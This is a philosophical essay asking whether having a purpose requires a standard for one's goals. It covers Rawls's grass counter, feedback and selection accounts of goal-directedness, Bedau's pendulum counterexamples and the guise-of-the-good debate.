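# Whether an agent's purposes need a standard that its goals answer to

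## The question and the argument behind it

An agent can test its actions by whether they bring about its goal. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the goal must itself meet some standard, such as being good or just. As Boyle and Lavin (2010) recount in *Goodness and Desire*, Aristotle held that all desire aims at some actual or apparent good, and philosophers from Thomas Aquinas to Elizabeth Anscombe agreed. A related argument concludes that a being whose goals answered to no standard would have only tendencies, not purposes. Its opponents reply that an agent can simply want something and act on that want. The disagreement extends to ethics, the philosophy of action, the theory of biological purpose and decision theory (the study of rational choice).

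In *A Theory of Justice*, the American political philosopher John Rawls (1999) imagines a man whose only pleasure is to count blades of grass in park squares and on well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and makes a living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls speaks only of the man's pleasure, but the example illustrates the question better if counting is also the only thing the man pursues for its own sake.

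Suppose a man's goal is to count the blades of grass on lawns. If a lawn has 40,212 blades and he counts 40,209, he has failed, and presumably he would agree. His goal also determines which hours he should keep and whether he should carry a notebook. It does not obviously determine whether counting grass is worth doing. The question is whether anything does and, if nothing does, whether he could still have the goal or would just be something that moves across lawns and produces numbers.

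Rawls thought that facts about the man settle whether counting is good for him. He defined a person's good as the successful execution of a rational plan of life, so he accepted that counting is this man's good if the man by nature enjoys nothing else and has no feasible way to change. But Rawls used the case to show that his definition holds even for someone who lacks the usual human preference for complex activities, not to ask what it takes to have a goal.

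### Terms

A *purpose* is an outcome that an agent acts in order to bring about, as opposed to one it merely causes. The grass counter acts in order to get a number, and flattening the grass is only a side effect.

A *tendency* is a system's disposition to reach or return to some state, whether or not the system aims at it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau gives the example of a marble in a bowl. If the marble is pushed up the side in any direction, it rolls back to the bottom, but the bottom is not the marble's goal.

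A *final goal* is one that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The man's final goal is counting, and he solves mathematical problems only for the money that lets him go on counting.

A goal sets a *success standard* for actions, which is whether they bring the goal about. A *standard for the goal* is a test that the goal itself could pass or fail. Goals that serve as means always have one, because they can serve their ends badly. For example, solving a problem for a client who never pays is a poor goal for the grass counter, given what he wants. Most people's final goals can also be tested, in a sense, against their other final goals, as when someone's love of gambling threatens a family that he also cares about. The grass counter's one final goal is not a means and has no other final goal to be weighed against, so neither test applies to it.

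Writers use "purpose" and "goal-directed" in different ways. Tugby, in *Teleology*, counts thermostats, and perhaps even the water cycle, as goal-directed systems, but he does not think that scientists who describe functions imply that all such systems are purposeful agents. *The Purpose of Purpose*, a forum post, goes further and identifies purpose with feedback that optimises for a target. Similarly, in a comment on Nora Ammann's *On the nature of purpose* (2021), Richard Kennaway defines purpose as the reference input of a control system, so that a thermostat acts purposively when it holds a room at a set temperature. If that is all a purpose is, there is very little difference between aiming at a state and being built to return to it, and the argument that follows is hard to set up.

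### The argument, step by step

1. To have a purpose, and not just a tendency, is to treat an outcome as worth bringing about.
2. To treat an outcome as worth bringing about is to apply a standard that it could fail.
3. An agent's having a goal cannot set a standard which that goal could fail.
4. So a purpose relies on a standard that is independent of the agent's having it.

Some versions add a further step:

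5. This standard is goodness or justice, and it stands beyond the agent altogether.

The case for step 1 begins with the contrast between the man and the marble. Both end up in a predictable place, and both get back on course after a disturbance. Something must make the man's case different, and a natural candidate is that he sees something in favour of counting. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, puts the thought as a question: if an agent acted intentionally and without compulsion, why did she do it, unless she saw something in favour of the action? Step 1 is thus closely related to the guise of the good, the thesis that an agent sees whatever it wants or intentionally pursues as good in some way.

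Rawls offers some indirect support in his account of self-respect, which includes a person's secure conviction that his plan of life is worth carrying out. Without it, he writes, people cannot pursue their plans with pleasure, or they lose the will to pursue them at all. This is a claim about human psychology, and it is weaker than step 1. A grass counter who came to think his counting worthless might continue joylessly for years, and nothing Rawls says about self-respect implies that he would then have no purpose.

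Step 2 depends on what "treating as worth it" involves. Suppose the man spends a wet afternoon counting on a bowling green. If he miscounts, he fails by the success standard. According to step 2, if he treated the afternoon as worth spending that way, he could also be wrong about that, even if his count was accurate. An attitude that nothing could show to be wrong would not be a judgment about the outcome. It would be closer to an itch, which makes a person scratch without indicating whether scratching is worthwhile.

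Step 3 is the claim that having a goal cannot set the test for whether that goal is worth pursuing. Suppose counting grass passed the test just because the man had it as his goal. Then counting parked cars, or smashing their windows, would also pass as soon as he took it up. A test that every goal passes just by being someone's goal is not a test at all, just as a teacher who marks whatever a pupil writes as correct is not really marking. The step does not affect the success standard, because having the goal still sets a test for the man's counts.

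The first three steps together imply step 4, but the word "relies" is ambiguous. Someone who plans his week by a horoscope relies on astrology in the sense that he uses it, though astrology is false. According to steps 1 and 2, an agent with a purpose treats an outcome in a certain way and applies a standard. It does not follow that the standard is sound or that the goal meets it. Anyone who wants step 4 to mean that a purpose needs a *valid* standard has to argue for that separately.

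### Why the fifth step needs more

Step 4 requires a standard independent of the agent's having this particular goal, but Step 5 requires one outside the agent altogether. Several candidates meet the first requirement but not the second.

Rawls's rational plan is one candidate for such a standard. On his account, counting grass could have failed to be the good of the man who counts it. If the man were neurotic and counted grass to avoid other people, and his condition were treatable, a different plan might well suit him better. Whether the goal is good for him therefore depends on his own nature and circumstances. Boyle and Lavin defend another candidate. They argue that anything capable of pursuing goals belongs to a kind with characteristic ends, and that these ends supply a measure of how well the individual is doing, as a rosebush does poorly if it fails to flower in season. They write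 that a human being can no more resign from that measure than stop being what it is. Their standard comes from what the person is and is independent of any odd project the person may take up.

Goodness also differs from justice. Bedau, who ties goals to value more closely than most, says explicitly that he does not mean ethical value, since water is good for a plant but not right, just or fair for it. The case of the grass counter raises another difficulty. He wrongs nobody by counting, so justice permits it, but justice permits many other activities too. A standard that merely permits counting cannot be the one he applies when he judges it, out of all the permitted activities, to be worth his time. In Rawls's theory, too, the principles of right constrain a person's plan from outside and leave its content to him. Anyone who wants to use justice in step 5 must explain how it could recommend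 goals as well as rule them out.

A neighbouring debate about meaning in life can make step 5 look better supported than it is. Wolf (2007) argues in a lecture that we cannot even conceive of meaning in life without granting value judgments some objectivity. Evers (2017), in *Meaning in life and the metaphysics of value*, denies that counterexamples to subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes determine whether their life has meaning, are enough to show that meaning requires objective value. But even if Wolf is right, her conclusion is about meaning, not purposes. A life spent counting blades of grass might strike almost anyone as having little meaning and still be full of purposes, such as finishing the count for each lawn.

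### Three readings

People who say that a purpose needs a standard for its goal may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

On the *concept reading*, an agent with purposes must have the concept of good, or one like it. Boyle and Lavin restrict this requirement to rational creatures. They think plants and animals can pursue ends without any such concept, but that action in rational creatures has its source in a power to bring things under the concept *good*. Rawls's grass counter would have the concept, since a clever adult who sells his skills surely knows what it is for something to be worthwhile. But a different grass counter might have the concepts of number, blade and lawn and none of worth, merit or point. On the general concept reading, he has no purpose, however methodically he works his way across the park. That is hard to accept, and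 it is even harder to accept that infants and dogs have no purposes.

The *correctness reading* does not require the agent to have a concept. Under this reading, having a purpose is a state that can be mistaken about its goal, whether or not the agent could put the mistake into words. Raz (2008), in *On the Guise of the Good*, allows for this by denying that agents need the concepts philosophers use to state the thesis. In his view, they need to believe that the action has some feature that is in fact good-making, and they may be wrong that the action has it. Under the correctness reading, the grass counter keeps his goal even if counting is worthless, because he is mistaken about it. He would lose it only if there were nothing for him to be wrong about. This reading is the most important for the argument because it distinguishes failing to meet a standard from having no standard to meet.

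The *worth reading* is the strongest in one respect, because under it a system has a goal only if reaching that goal is in fact good, at least for the system. Bedau comes close to this reading. He proposes that the marble in the bowl lacks a goal because its return to the bottom is of no value to anything, but that the same marble and bowl would be part of a goal-directed system if they became a creature's organ of balance, because the creature would benefit. Rawls's man would pass this test because he enjoys counting grass. But if he stopped enjoying it and the habit slowly ruined his health, the worth reading seems to imply that he would no longer have the goal of counting grass, even though he still got up at dawn to do it. Bedau's examples are organs, instruments and foraging birds, and his proposal is much more plausible for them than for people, who often pursue things that do them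 no good.

Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, takes a position between the correctness and worth readings. He holds that a person can desire something that isn't good, but only by mistakenly believing that it has some desirable character. The character itself must be a real form of good. If the grass counter is drawn to the lawn by the prospect of peace of mind, he could be wrong that counting will bring it, but not that it is worth having.

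### What is in dispute, and who denies what

The dispute is about whether an agent could have a goal without a standard for it. Almost all parties accept the weaker claim that an observer can judge anyone's goal by some standard. A passer-by may find grass counting silly and a former teacher may think it a waste of talent, but neither opinion bears on whether the man has the goal. Bedau points out, against the idea that goals depend on the observer, that caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not make the marble and bowl goal-directed. The argument also does not assume that purposes exist. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg, whose exchange with Daniel Dennett is summarised by Ammann, holds that natural selection explains purpose away, but he could accept every step as an account of what a purpose would require if there were any.

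The replies dispute different parts of the argument. Those who hold the Humean view, that reason can criticise means and beliefs but not final goals, usually deny step 1 and say that wanting something doesn't require any thought of the good. On the simplest such theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, a desire for tea is just a disposition to get some. Velleman also rejects step 1 in *The Guise of the Good*, where he mocks the agent of much philosophy as a "square" who does nothing intentionally unless he finds it desirable. In a passage that Boyle and Lavin quote, he also objects to step 2, arguing that even if desiring something means regarding it as "to be brought about", the desire is not an attempt to be right about whether it really is to be brought about. Step 3 attracts fewer objections because it claims so little. Those who believe in constitutive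 standards, which apply to a thing because of the kind of thing it is, as truth is said to apply to belief, can accept the argument through step 4 but reject step 5, since they derive the standard from agency itself. Boyle and Lavin can also reject only step 5, but they would derive the standard from human nature instead of bare agency. Raz objects only to the concept reading, and he defends a claim similar to step 1.

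## The difference between aiming at something and tending towards it

The case for step 1 began with the contrast between the grass counter, who aims at something, and the marble, which does not. If someone could explain that difference without mentioning value, an agent might have a purpose without seeing anything in favour of its goal, and step 1 would lose much of its support. Scientists and philosophers have been trying to explain it this way since the 1940s.

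### Goals as self-correction

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to define purpose only by how an object and its surroundings change each other. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things.

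Rosenblueth and his co-authors separate active behaviour, in which the object supplies the energy, from passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown stone. Active behaviour counts as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. They then concentrate on purposeful behaviour that uses negative feedback, in which signals from the goal indicate how far away the object is and the object acts to reduce the gap. A torpedo that seeks its target works like this. A clock runs in an orderly way but doesn't qualify, because it has no final condition to move towards.

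"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also discusses a person lifting a glass of water. Someone who wants a drink doesn't command each muscle to contract by a certain amount. She chooses the purpose and the movement follows. In patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches the mouth, much as a machine with badly damped feedback overshoots a moving target. The water spills, but the patient is still pursuing the goal she misses.

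One of Rosenblueth and colleagues' own examples makes feedback look less essential. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog could alter the strike once it has begun, yet it is hard to deny that the snake is aiming at the frog. The researchers classify the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, although they also write that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it.

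The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel defended a version of the account on which, roughly, a system has a goal if its behaviour is both *plastic* and *persistent* with respect to some state. Behaviour is plastic if the system can reach the state by different paths or from different starting points. It is persistent if, within limits, the system adjusts to internal changes or outside events that would otherwise keep it from the state.

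Nagel's example, which Bedau simplifies, is that a mammal's blood stays at about 90% water. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks and the proportion of water rises, the kidneys remove water faster and the muscles release it more slowly. If the animal sweats and the proportion falls, the reverse happens. Unless something breaks down, the proportion returns to about 90%. This description explains an apparent goal by ordinary causes and measurable quantities, without mentioning what the water is good for.

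### Systems that merely settle

Bedau objects that far too many things pass the test. The marble in the bowl passes, and so does a pendulum slowed by friction, though neither has a goal. The pendulum comes to rest at the lowest point of its swing wherever it starts, and does so again after a gust of wind. Nagel himself conceded that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would qualify.

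The 1943 classification may handle the marble better, because the push supplies the energy for the marble's return, so its behaviour looks passive. But this defence is weak, because a pendulum with a battery and electromagnet has its own supply of energy, and few would say that the battery gives it a goal.

Another response is to accept that marbles have goals. Babcock (2023), in *Teleology and function in non-living nature*, does so, following the biologist Daniel McShea. On their view, a thing is more goal-directed the further it can stray from its path and still return. A falling rock is barely goal-directed, a ball in a bowl is slightly more so, and a bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient towards food is highly goal-directed. Babcock thinks that people deny goals to marbles mainly because they understand gravity. If someone discovered a law that predicted the bacterium's path almost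 perfectly, the bacterium would look more like a falling rock, but its behaviour would not have changed. Nagel similarly conceded that pendulums might well have counted as goal-directed before Newton. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* reproduces a passage in which he leaves it open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

Babcock is right that a behaviour can still have a goal once we know how it works. But degrees of persistence don't seem to measure the right thing, as Bedau's remark about malfunctioning systems illustrates. Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees has a bad sensor, so it holds the room at 26 and corrects every departure from that temperature. By the tests of plasticity and persistence, its goal is 26 degrees and it is working perfectly. But a goal is supposed to set a standard of success, and a system can fail to meet that standard only if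 its goal can differ from the state it tends to reach.

### Six attempts to exclude the pendulum

Defenders of the account have tried to save it by adding a condition that real goal-seekers meet and pendulums do not. Bedau examines six such conditions, several of which use Nagel's notion of independence. Two variables are independent in this sense if, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the other at the same moment.

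Requiring at least two independent variables to govern a goal-directed system rules out a simple pendulum and a marble in a bowl, but it doesn't rule out every system without a goal. Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, so this pendulum meets the requirement, yet it has no goal. The same is true of a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, since the pull of gravity on it varies with the balloon's height, which depends on atmospheric pressure. Such cases are common, because the length, mass or air resistance of most real pendulums varies a little.

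Gravity is still the only force that brings these pendulums back. A defender could therefore require at least two independent *restoring* forces, just as the kidneys and muscles both act to restore the blood. Bedau responds with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism now pull the bob back independently, but the pendulum still has no goal.

If restoring forces had to be coordinated for a system to count as goal-directed, the magnetic pendulum would not count, because gravity and the magnet act independently. But neither would the system that regulates water in the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water and not to each other.

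Nagel also suggested that the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces. They are not independent in a pendulum, because the force that restores the bob balances the force that displaces it. But they are not independent in anything that successfully maintains a goal, either. If the kidneys worked at the same rate however much the animal drank, they would not be regulating anything. Nagel's condition excludes real goal-seekers because they adjust to disturbances, which is the behaviour that made them look goal-directed.

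After the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised this proposal, Nagel revised it to disregard any balance that the system itself brings about. He used the example of the Watt governor, a device with spinning arms that controls the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so only the way the parts fit together links the two. Bedau points out that the same holds for the marble, whose return depends on the structure of the bowl. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing balances a push any longer.

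The last condition, which Bedau takes from Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal link between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with an absurd pendulum that has no goal even though this link is extremely indirect. Its steel bob hangs on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole apparatus hangs from the bob of a second pendulum inside a gravity-free chamber. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the temperature in the chamber depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge.

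The failure of six conditions doesn't prove that a seventh would fail, and Bedau relies on another of his papers for a general argument against all such conditions. He also says only in a note that accounts based on internal mechanisms face similar problems. Defenders of those accounts could point out that none of his pendulums contains anything that records where the bob should be and compares this with where it is. A thermostat does something like this, and so, in a much richer way, does a man who uses a notebook to keep track of how much of a lawn he has left to count. Richard Kennaway's definition of purpose as the reference input of a control system relies on such a component.

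A defender of this reply would have to explain what makes some part of a system a record of where the system *should* be, rather than just another cause of where it ends up. This is easy for a thermostat, because a person set the dial, but that explanation isn't available for a woodpecker, since no one set a target for it.

### What the marble lacks, according to Bedau

Bedau extends his argument about the marble to equilibrium systems in general. He argues that they are not goal-directed when the behaviour that maintains their equilibrium is "of no value for anything". He offers value as a necessary condition for goal-directedness, not as a full account of goals.

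Bedau's main evidence is the marble that becomes an organ of balance. He adds a marble and bowl that people use to measure how stable a surface is. In both cases the marble rolls as it did before, but it now benefits someone. Bedau considers whether the larger system, rather than the benefit, might explain the goal. He thinks not, because a complex solar system full of moons and comets could contain a simple equilibrium system without anything there having a goal.

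The solar system example shows that complexity is not enough, but it doesn't show that benefit is what matters, because the organ and the instrument each involve a creature that already has goals. Suppose a burglar uses the marble to check that a ledge is stable, climbs in and breaks his leg on the stairs. The measurement did him no good, but the marble still served his goal. Bedau allows for such cases in a note, where he writes that a goal-directed system need not actually be of value, because an appropriate person might merely have believed or intended it to be. This makes the diagnosis more plausible but less unified, since it requires a real benefit from a kidney and only an imagined one from the burglar's marble.

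On Bedau's account of benefit, X is good for Y only if Y has interests of its own, these interests are independent of any value that a third party places on Y, and X promotes them or is part of them. Water is good for a plant in this sense, even though the plant takes no interest in it. Water is not good for the vortex in a draining bath, even though the vortex would vanish without it. Bedau admits that explaining why plants have interests and specks of dust don't would require a theory of value, which he doesn't offer.

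One traditional theory is that a thing's good consists in fulfilling its natural function or end. If Bedau adopted this theory, his account would be circular, because it would explain goals by what is good for a thing and what is good for it by its goals. He replies that his diagnosis doesn't depend on the theory, and that even a circular account could still be informative about how goals and values are related. It may be, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether the vortex has a goal or a good.

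Bedau's "Where's the Good in Teleology?", as Allen, Bekoff and Lauder summarise it in *Nature's Purposes*, distinguishes three grades of involvement that value can have in teleology. At the lowest grade, a thing merely has good effects, perhaps by accident. At the middle grade, selection favours a thing for effects that are good, but not because they are good. At the highest grade, something selects the thing because it is good, as when a person consciously anticipates a benefit. Bedau places biology at the middle grade. Swimming is good for fish, and natural selection favoured fins because they helped fish to swim, but the goodness of swimming played no part in the process.

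### Selection without value

Many philosophers think an account of biological goals shouldn't mention goodness if goodness plays no part in the process. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) rejects the theory of selected effects, but describes it as the most widely accepted of the accounts that explain a trait's function by its causal history.

These accounts draw a good deal on Larry Wright's work. On his definition, as Allen and colleagues report it, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. For example, animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. But Wright himself observed that a chair has a function and no goals, since it cannot act. To account for goals, a selection theorist could add that an animal's goal is whatever result led natural selection to favour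 its behaviour. A woodpecker's goal would then be to get grubs, because earlier woodpeckers that searched in this way got grubs and left more offspring.

The main advantage of explaining functions by their history is that a thing can have a function it fails to perform. Ruth Millikan argues that a diseased heart has the function of pumping blood even if it can't pump at all, because the pumping of earlier hearts explains why it is there. Karen Neander also argues that theories that leave out history can't explain why organs are *supposed* to do things they may be unable to do. Neither philosopher has to say that pumping blood is good. The same kind of history might determine what state a woodpecker's internal controls are supposed to reach.

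In *A Functional Naturalism*, Nguyen recounts Bedau's counterexample of a lifeless world where a population of crystals undergoes natural selection although nothing has a function. Crystals could do this if they grew, broke up and passed on irregularities in their structure to the fragments, and if some irregularities helped them spread. The helpful irregularities would be there because of what they do. But it seems odd to say that a crystal has them *for* spreading, since nothing is better off when the crystal spreads.

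Some philosophers accept that crystals have functions, a response that *Do Clay Crystals and Rocks Have Functions?* calls biting the bullet. Nguyen offers naturalists another response, which is to restrict functions to the parts of living things. That would exclude crystals, but naturalists would then need to explain why life makes the difference. An obvious explanation is that living things can be well or badly off.

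Justin Garson has tried another restriction because his own version of the theory faces a similar problem with rocks on a beach. Waves grind down the soft rocks and leave the hard ones, so hardness looks like a selected effect. According to Babcock, Garson answers that the rocks interact too little to form a population, so selection doesn't act on them. Pierrick Bourrat replies, using an example of Darwin's, that a drought can select between two plants at the edge of a desert even if they don't interact at all.

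Millikan's more general reply is that many writers on function assume they are analysing a concept, while her own definition belongs to a theory. She holds that the definition should be judged by how well the theory explains biological phenomena, not by what people are inclined to say about imaginary cases. This is a reasonable defence of a theory of biological function, but it helps less with the present question, which is partly about the concept of a purpose.

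Nguyen also argues that a thing can have functions without any history of selection. He expects biologists eventually to build a living cell from molecules. Some part of the cell would take in resources and use them for growth and repair, and the cell would die without it. He thinks fuelling the cell would be this part's function, even though the cell had no ancestors. To show that the function doesn't come from the makers' intentions, he imagines a biologist who hits her head and then builds an identical cell, falsely believing that this part stores information. The part's biological function seems to be the same whatever she believes. A selection theorist can deny this, but the example suggests that people assign functions by looking at what keeps a living thing alive.

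### Self-maintenance and natural powers

Organisational theories start from that thought. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, whose version Babcock discusses, hold that living things are goal-directed because they contain networks of parts that constrain and depend on one another. The heart, for example, supplies the lungs with blood and depends on them for oxygen. A candle flame also helps sustain itself, by melting wax and drawing in air, but it doesn't make or repair its wick. Mossio and Bich class flames, hurricanes and the water cycle as mere cycles, which depend largely on outside conditions. Babcock objects that they give no example of how the closed organisation of living things works, and he thinks even a hurricane has goals to a low degree.

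This approach might supply what Bedau leaves out. A plant produces and repairs the parts it depends on and a bathtub vortex does not, which may be why water is good for the plant but not for the vortex. An organisational theorist could call this a value-free account of goals, and Bedau could call it the start of an account of what is good for plants, but they may have little left to disagree about.

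However, continuing to exist doesn't always mean doing well. Garson objects that a panic disorder helps to maintain itself, so an organisational theorist would have to say that it has a function. The disorder persists at the expense of the person who has it. A natural reply is that only maintaining the whole organism counts, but this makes it harder to explain goals that harm the organism.

Another view is that natural powers already have ends. On this view, salt's power to dissolve is a power *for* dissolving, even if the salt never touches water. This resembles the Aristotelian view, which Allen and colleagues describe, that natural objects have intrinsic purposes and fulfil them unless something interferes. Galileo discredited that view in physics, but a modern defender of powers need not believe that stones aim to reach the ground. However, things have many powers that are not goals.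 A vase has the power to shatter, and nobody thinks that it aims to. A powers theorist still has to say which powers amount to goals, and may well have to appeal to self-correction, selection, self-maintenance or benefit.

### A homing missile and a dog after chocolate

A homing missile turns towards its target from many starting points and gets back on course after a gust of wind. On the feedback account it has a goal, and Rosenblueth and his co-authors call such machines intrinsically purposeful. A powers theorist can agree, but an organisational theorist must attribute any goal to the people who fired the missile, because it doesn't maintain itself and is destroyed if it succeeds. Wright meant his definition to apply beyond biology, so it can cover the missile even though natural selection did not produce it. The missile's heat sensor is presumably there because such sensors steer missiles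 to their targets.

Bedau can treat the missile like the marble that tests a surface, as part of a larger system of people who benefit from it, or at least meant to. But if an identical missile came together by chance in a scrapyard and began to chase aircraft, it would benefit nobody, and nobody would have intended it to. Bedau and a selection theorist would both have to say that it had no goal, although it would fly exactly as the first one does.

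Suppose the scrapyard missile always passes ten metres behind the aircraft. It could be missing them or successfully following them at a distance, and nothing about how it flies has to settle which. For an ordinary missile, the designers' plans settle it. The scrapyard missile has no such plans, so it may only tend towards aircraft rather than aim at them, however sophisticated its movements are.

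A dog that seeks chocolate is a harder case for Bedau. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, but many go to some trouble to get it. Suppose a dog has learned to open the kitchen cupboard, and when its owner ties the door shut, it searches the shopping bags instead. It clearly has the goal of eating chocolate. The feedback account can accommodate this, because plasticity and persistence don't depend on whether the outcome is harmful. A powers account can accommodate it too.

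An organisational theorist would probably have to appeal to the dog's appetite in general, which usually keeps it alive, rather than to its pursuit of chocolate. A selection theorist could say that a taste for rich food helped the dog's ancestors to survive. But this seems to make nourishment the goal and chocolate a failed attempt to get it, when the dog is after the chocolate. Its evolutionary history may explain why it wants such things without determining what it wants.

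Bedau could also appeal to the usual benefits of appetite, or count the pleasure of eating chocolate among the dog's interests. His note about believed value is less promising here, since it mentions a person and it isn't clear that a dog believes anything to be of value. These answers weaken the diagnosis. If a pursuit can pass the test by being pleasant, or by coming from a capacity that is usually useful, very few pursuits will fail. The test might still exclude marbles and pendulums, which is all Bedau needs for his original problem, but it would no longer show that reaching a goal must be good, on the whole, for the creature that has it.

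### What the woodpecker needs

If Bedau can deal with the dog example, his diagnosis supports the worth reading, provided that "good" means good for the system. It doesn't support the concept reading, because one of his standard examples of a goal-directed system is a woodpecker hunting for grubs, and the hunt benefits the bird whether or not it has any thoughts about goodness. For people, his note about believed value gives some support to the correctness reading, because the burglar could have tested the ledge on purpose even if he was wrong to think that testing it would help him.

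The diagnosis doesn't support step 5 either. The woodpecker's good consists in things like survival and health. These don't depend on what any third party thinks of the bird or on which grub it is chasing, but they are not beyond the bird. Bedau also leaves open what kind of fact this good is. He claims only that teleology and value are linked, so someone who thinks people project value onto nature could accept the link and conclude that people project goals onto it too.

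Bedau's biological cases support even step 1 less than they might seem to. Step 1 concerns an agent who treats an outcome as worth bringing about, which resembles the highest of Bedau's three grades, where a person acts because she anticipates something good. The biological cases belong to the middle grade. A woodpecker benefits from grubs, but that benefit need not be what moves it to hunt. Someone who thinks that agents see their goals as good therefore has to show this from what it is to want something or to act intentionally, rather than from biological cases like this one.

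## The claim that whatever is wanted is wanted as good

The main support for step 1 is the guise of the good, the thesis that people cannot want anything without seeing something good about it. A woodpecker, by contrast, can hunt for grubs without seeing anything good about them.

Plato argues for this claim in the *Meno*. Meno says that some people desire bad things. Socrates asks whether these people expect the things to benefit them or know they will be harmed. Those who expect a benefit don't realise that the things are bad, so they really desire something good. Those who know about the harm must also know that it will make them miserable, and nobody wants to be miserable. Socrates concludes that nobody desires what is bad. But his argument covers only things that are bad for the person who wants them. Even if it succeeds, someone could still want something he considers neither good nor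 bad, such as an accurate count of the blades of grass on a lawn.

Aristotle allowed for mistakes by speaking of the *apparent* good, and Aquinas does the same in the *Summa Theologica*, where he writes that a person can will something that isn't good as long as he apprehends it as good. Aquinas also holds that people will everything for the sake of one last end, their complete good. According to Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* (2015), modern defenders generally do without this second claim and don't think that all our desires depend on a master desire for the good. Willows (2022) argues that they have also lost sight of the metaphysics behind the thesis. For Aristotle and Aquinas, it rested on an equivalence between being good and being actual, and was not primarily a claim about intentions.

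Elizabeth Anscombe helped revive the thesis in the twentieth century, although scholars disagree about whether she accepted it. She held that intentional actions are those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If we keep asking a person what she wants something for, the questions stop when she gives a "desirability characterisation", an answer that shows what is desirable about it. Donald Davidson wrote that when someone acts for a reason there is, from his point of view, "something to be said for the action". Raz makes the thesis a claim about intentions, so he doesn't have to find an apparent good in every passing urge. He thinks an intention includes a belief that the action has some value, much as fear includes a belief that something is dangerous.

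"Good" here covers more than moral good. Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, points out that psychopaths are not counterexamples to the thesis, because someone indifferent to morality can still pursue what he thinks good in other ways. Kirwin gives the example of a person who makes a cutting remark because it will hurt. She may sincerely judge the remark morally bad and still see some other kind of good in making it. The good also doesn't have to outweigh the bad. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are ruining his health fits the thesis if he expects to enjoy the next one. Because the thesis requires so little, it gives step 5 hardly any support. For example, a man who finds counting grass soothing sees some good in it without any thought of justice.

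### Why an action should make sense to its agent

The usual argument for the thesis has two premises:

1. If someone acts for a reason, the action makes sense to that person.
2. An action makes sense to a person only if he or she sees some good in it.
3. So anyone who acts for a reason sees some good in the action.

Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, uses the true story of a man called Dave to explain what "makes sense" means here. Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car coming, and it occurred to him that he should kneel in the road and let it hit him. He knelt, and the car stopped just in time. When the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave had no idea, and some 25 years later he still had none.

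Boswell adds an imaginary sequel in which therapy reveals that Dave had a repressed fear of seeming a failure to his father, and that kneeling was a kind of prayer for forgiveness. This would explain why he knelt, but it would not have been *his* reason for kneeling, because he was unaware of it at the time. In the sense that matters to the argument, an action makes sense to someone only if that person sees a point to it.

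The first premise is close to a truism, since anyone who acts for a reason presumably has some reason in mind. The second premise claims more, because it implies that some answers to "Why?" are inadequate. The philosopher Philip Clark imagines a man who spray-paints his left shoe so that it will weigh a little more than the right one. The man is right that the paint adds weight, but he isn't making performance art or playing a game in which the shoes will be weighed, and he doesn't understand why anyone would ask. He has answered the question, but his answer doesn't help us see the point of painting the shoe.

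Tenenbaum gives a less peculiar example in a later handbook entry. If someone says she is pumping water so that it will flow a mile further south, we naturally ask why she wants that. If she says it will reach children who would otherwise have no clean water, we don't need to ask anything else. Defenders of the second premise say that only the answer about the children identifies a good she sees in pumping.

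### A saucer of mud and a man who turns on radios

Anscombe gives the most famous test of the second premise. A man says he wants a saucer of mud, but not for anything. He explains that philosophers have taught him that anything can be an object of desire, and this happens to be what he wants. Anscombe thinks this explanation is nonsense. We would understand him if he wanted the mud for a rustic centrepiece on the dining table, but he rejects every suggestion of that kind.

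Tenenbaum objects that a saucer of mud is not a complete object of desire, because it is neither an action nor a state of affairs. Nobody can believe a saucer of mud either, but that reflects the grammar of "believe", not the limits of belief. Milona and Schroeder, in *Desiring Under the Proper Guise*, make a related point about ordinary desires. If Sue wants a coke, she must want to stand in some relation to it, such as drinking it or owning it so that she can give it away. The man who wants the mud may be baffling partly because he hasn't told us what he wants to do with it.

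The example is easy to complete, since the man might want to hold a saucer of mud for an hour with no further end in view. That is still very odd, but an opponent of the thesis can insist that the desire is coherent and merely rare. The grass counter's desire was complete from the start, since counting is an action. Raz has used counting blades of grass as the same kind of example as the mud.

Warren Quinn's example avoids the complaint too. He describes a man who is disposed to turn on any radio within reach, but not in order to hear music or the news, or to bring about anything else by having it on. Quinn argues that such a disposition cannot make it rational to turn on a radio. If he is right, a desire that gives someone a reason to act must be more than a disposition to act.

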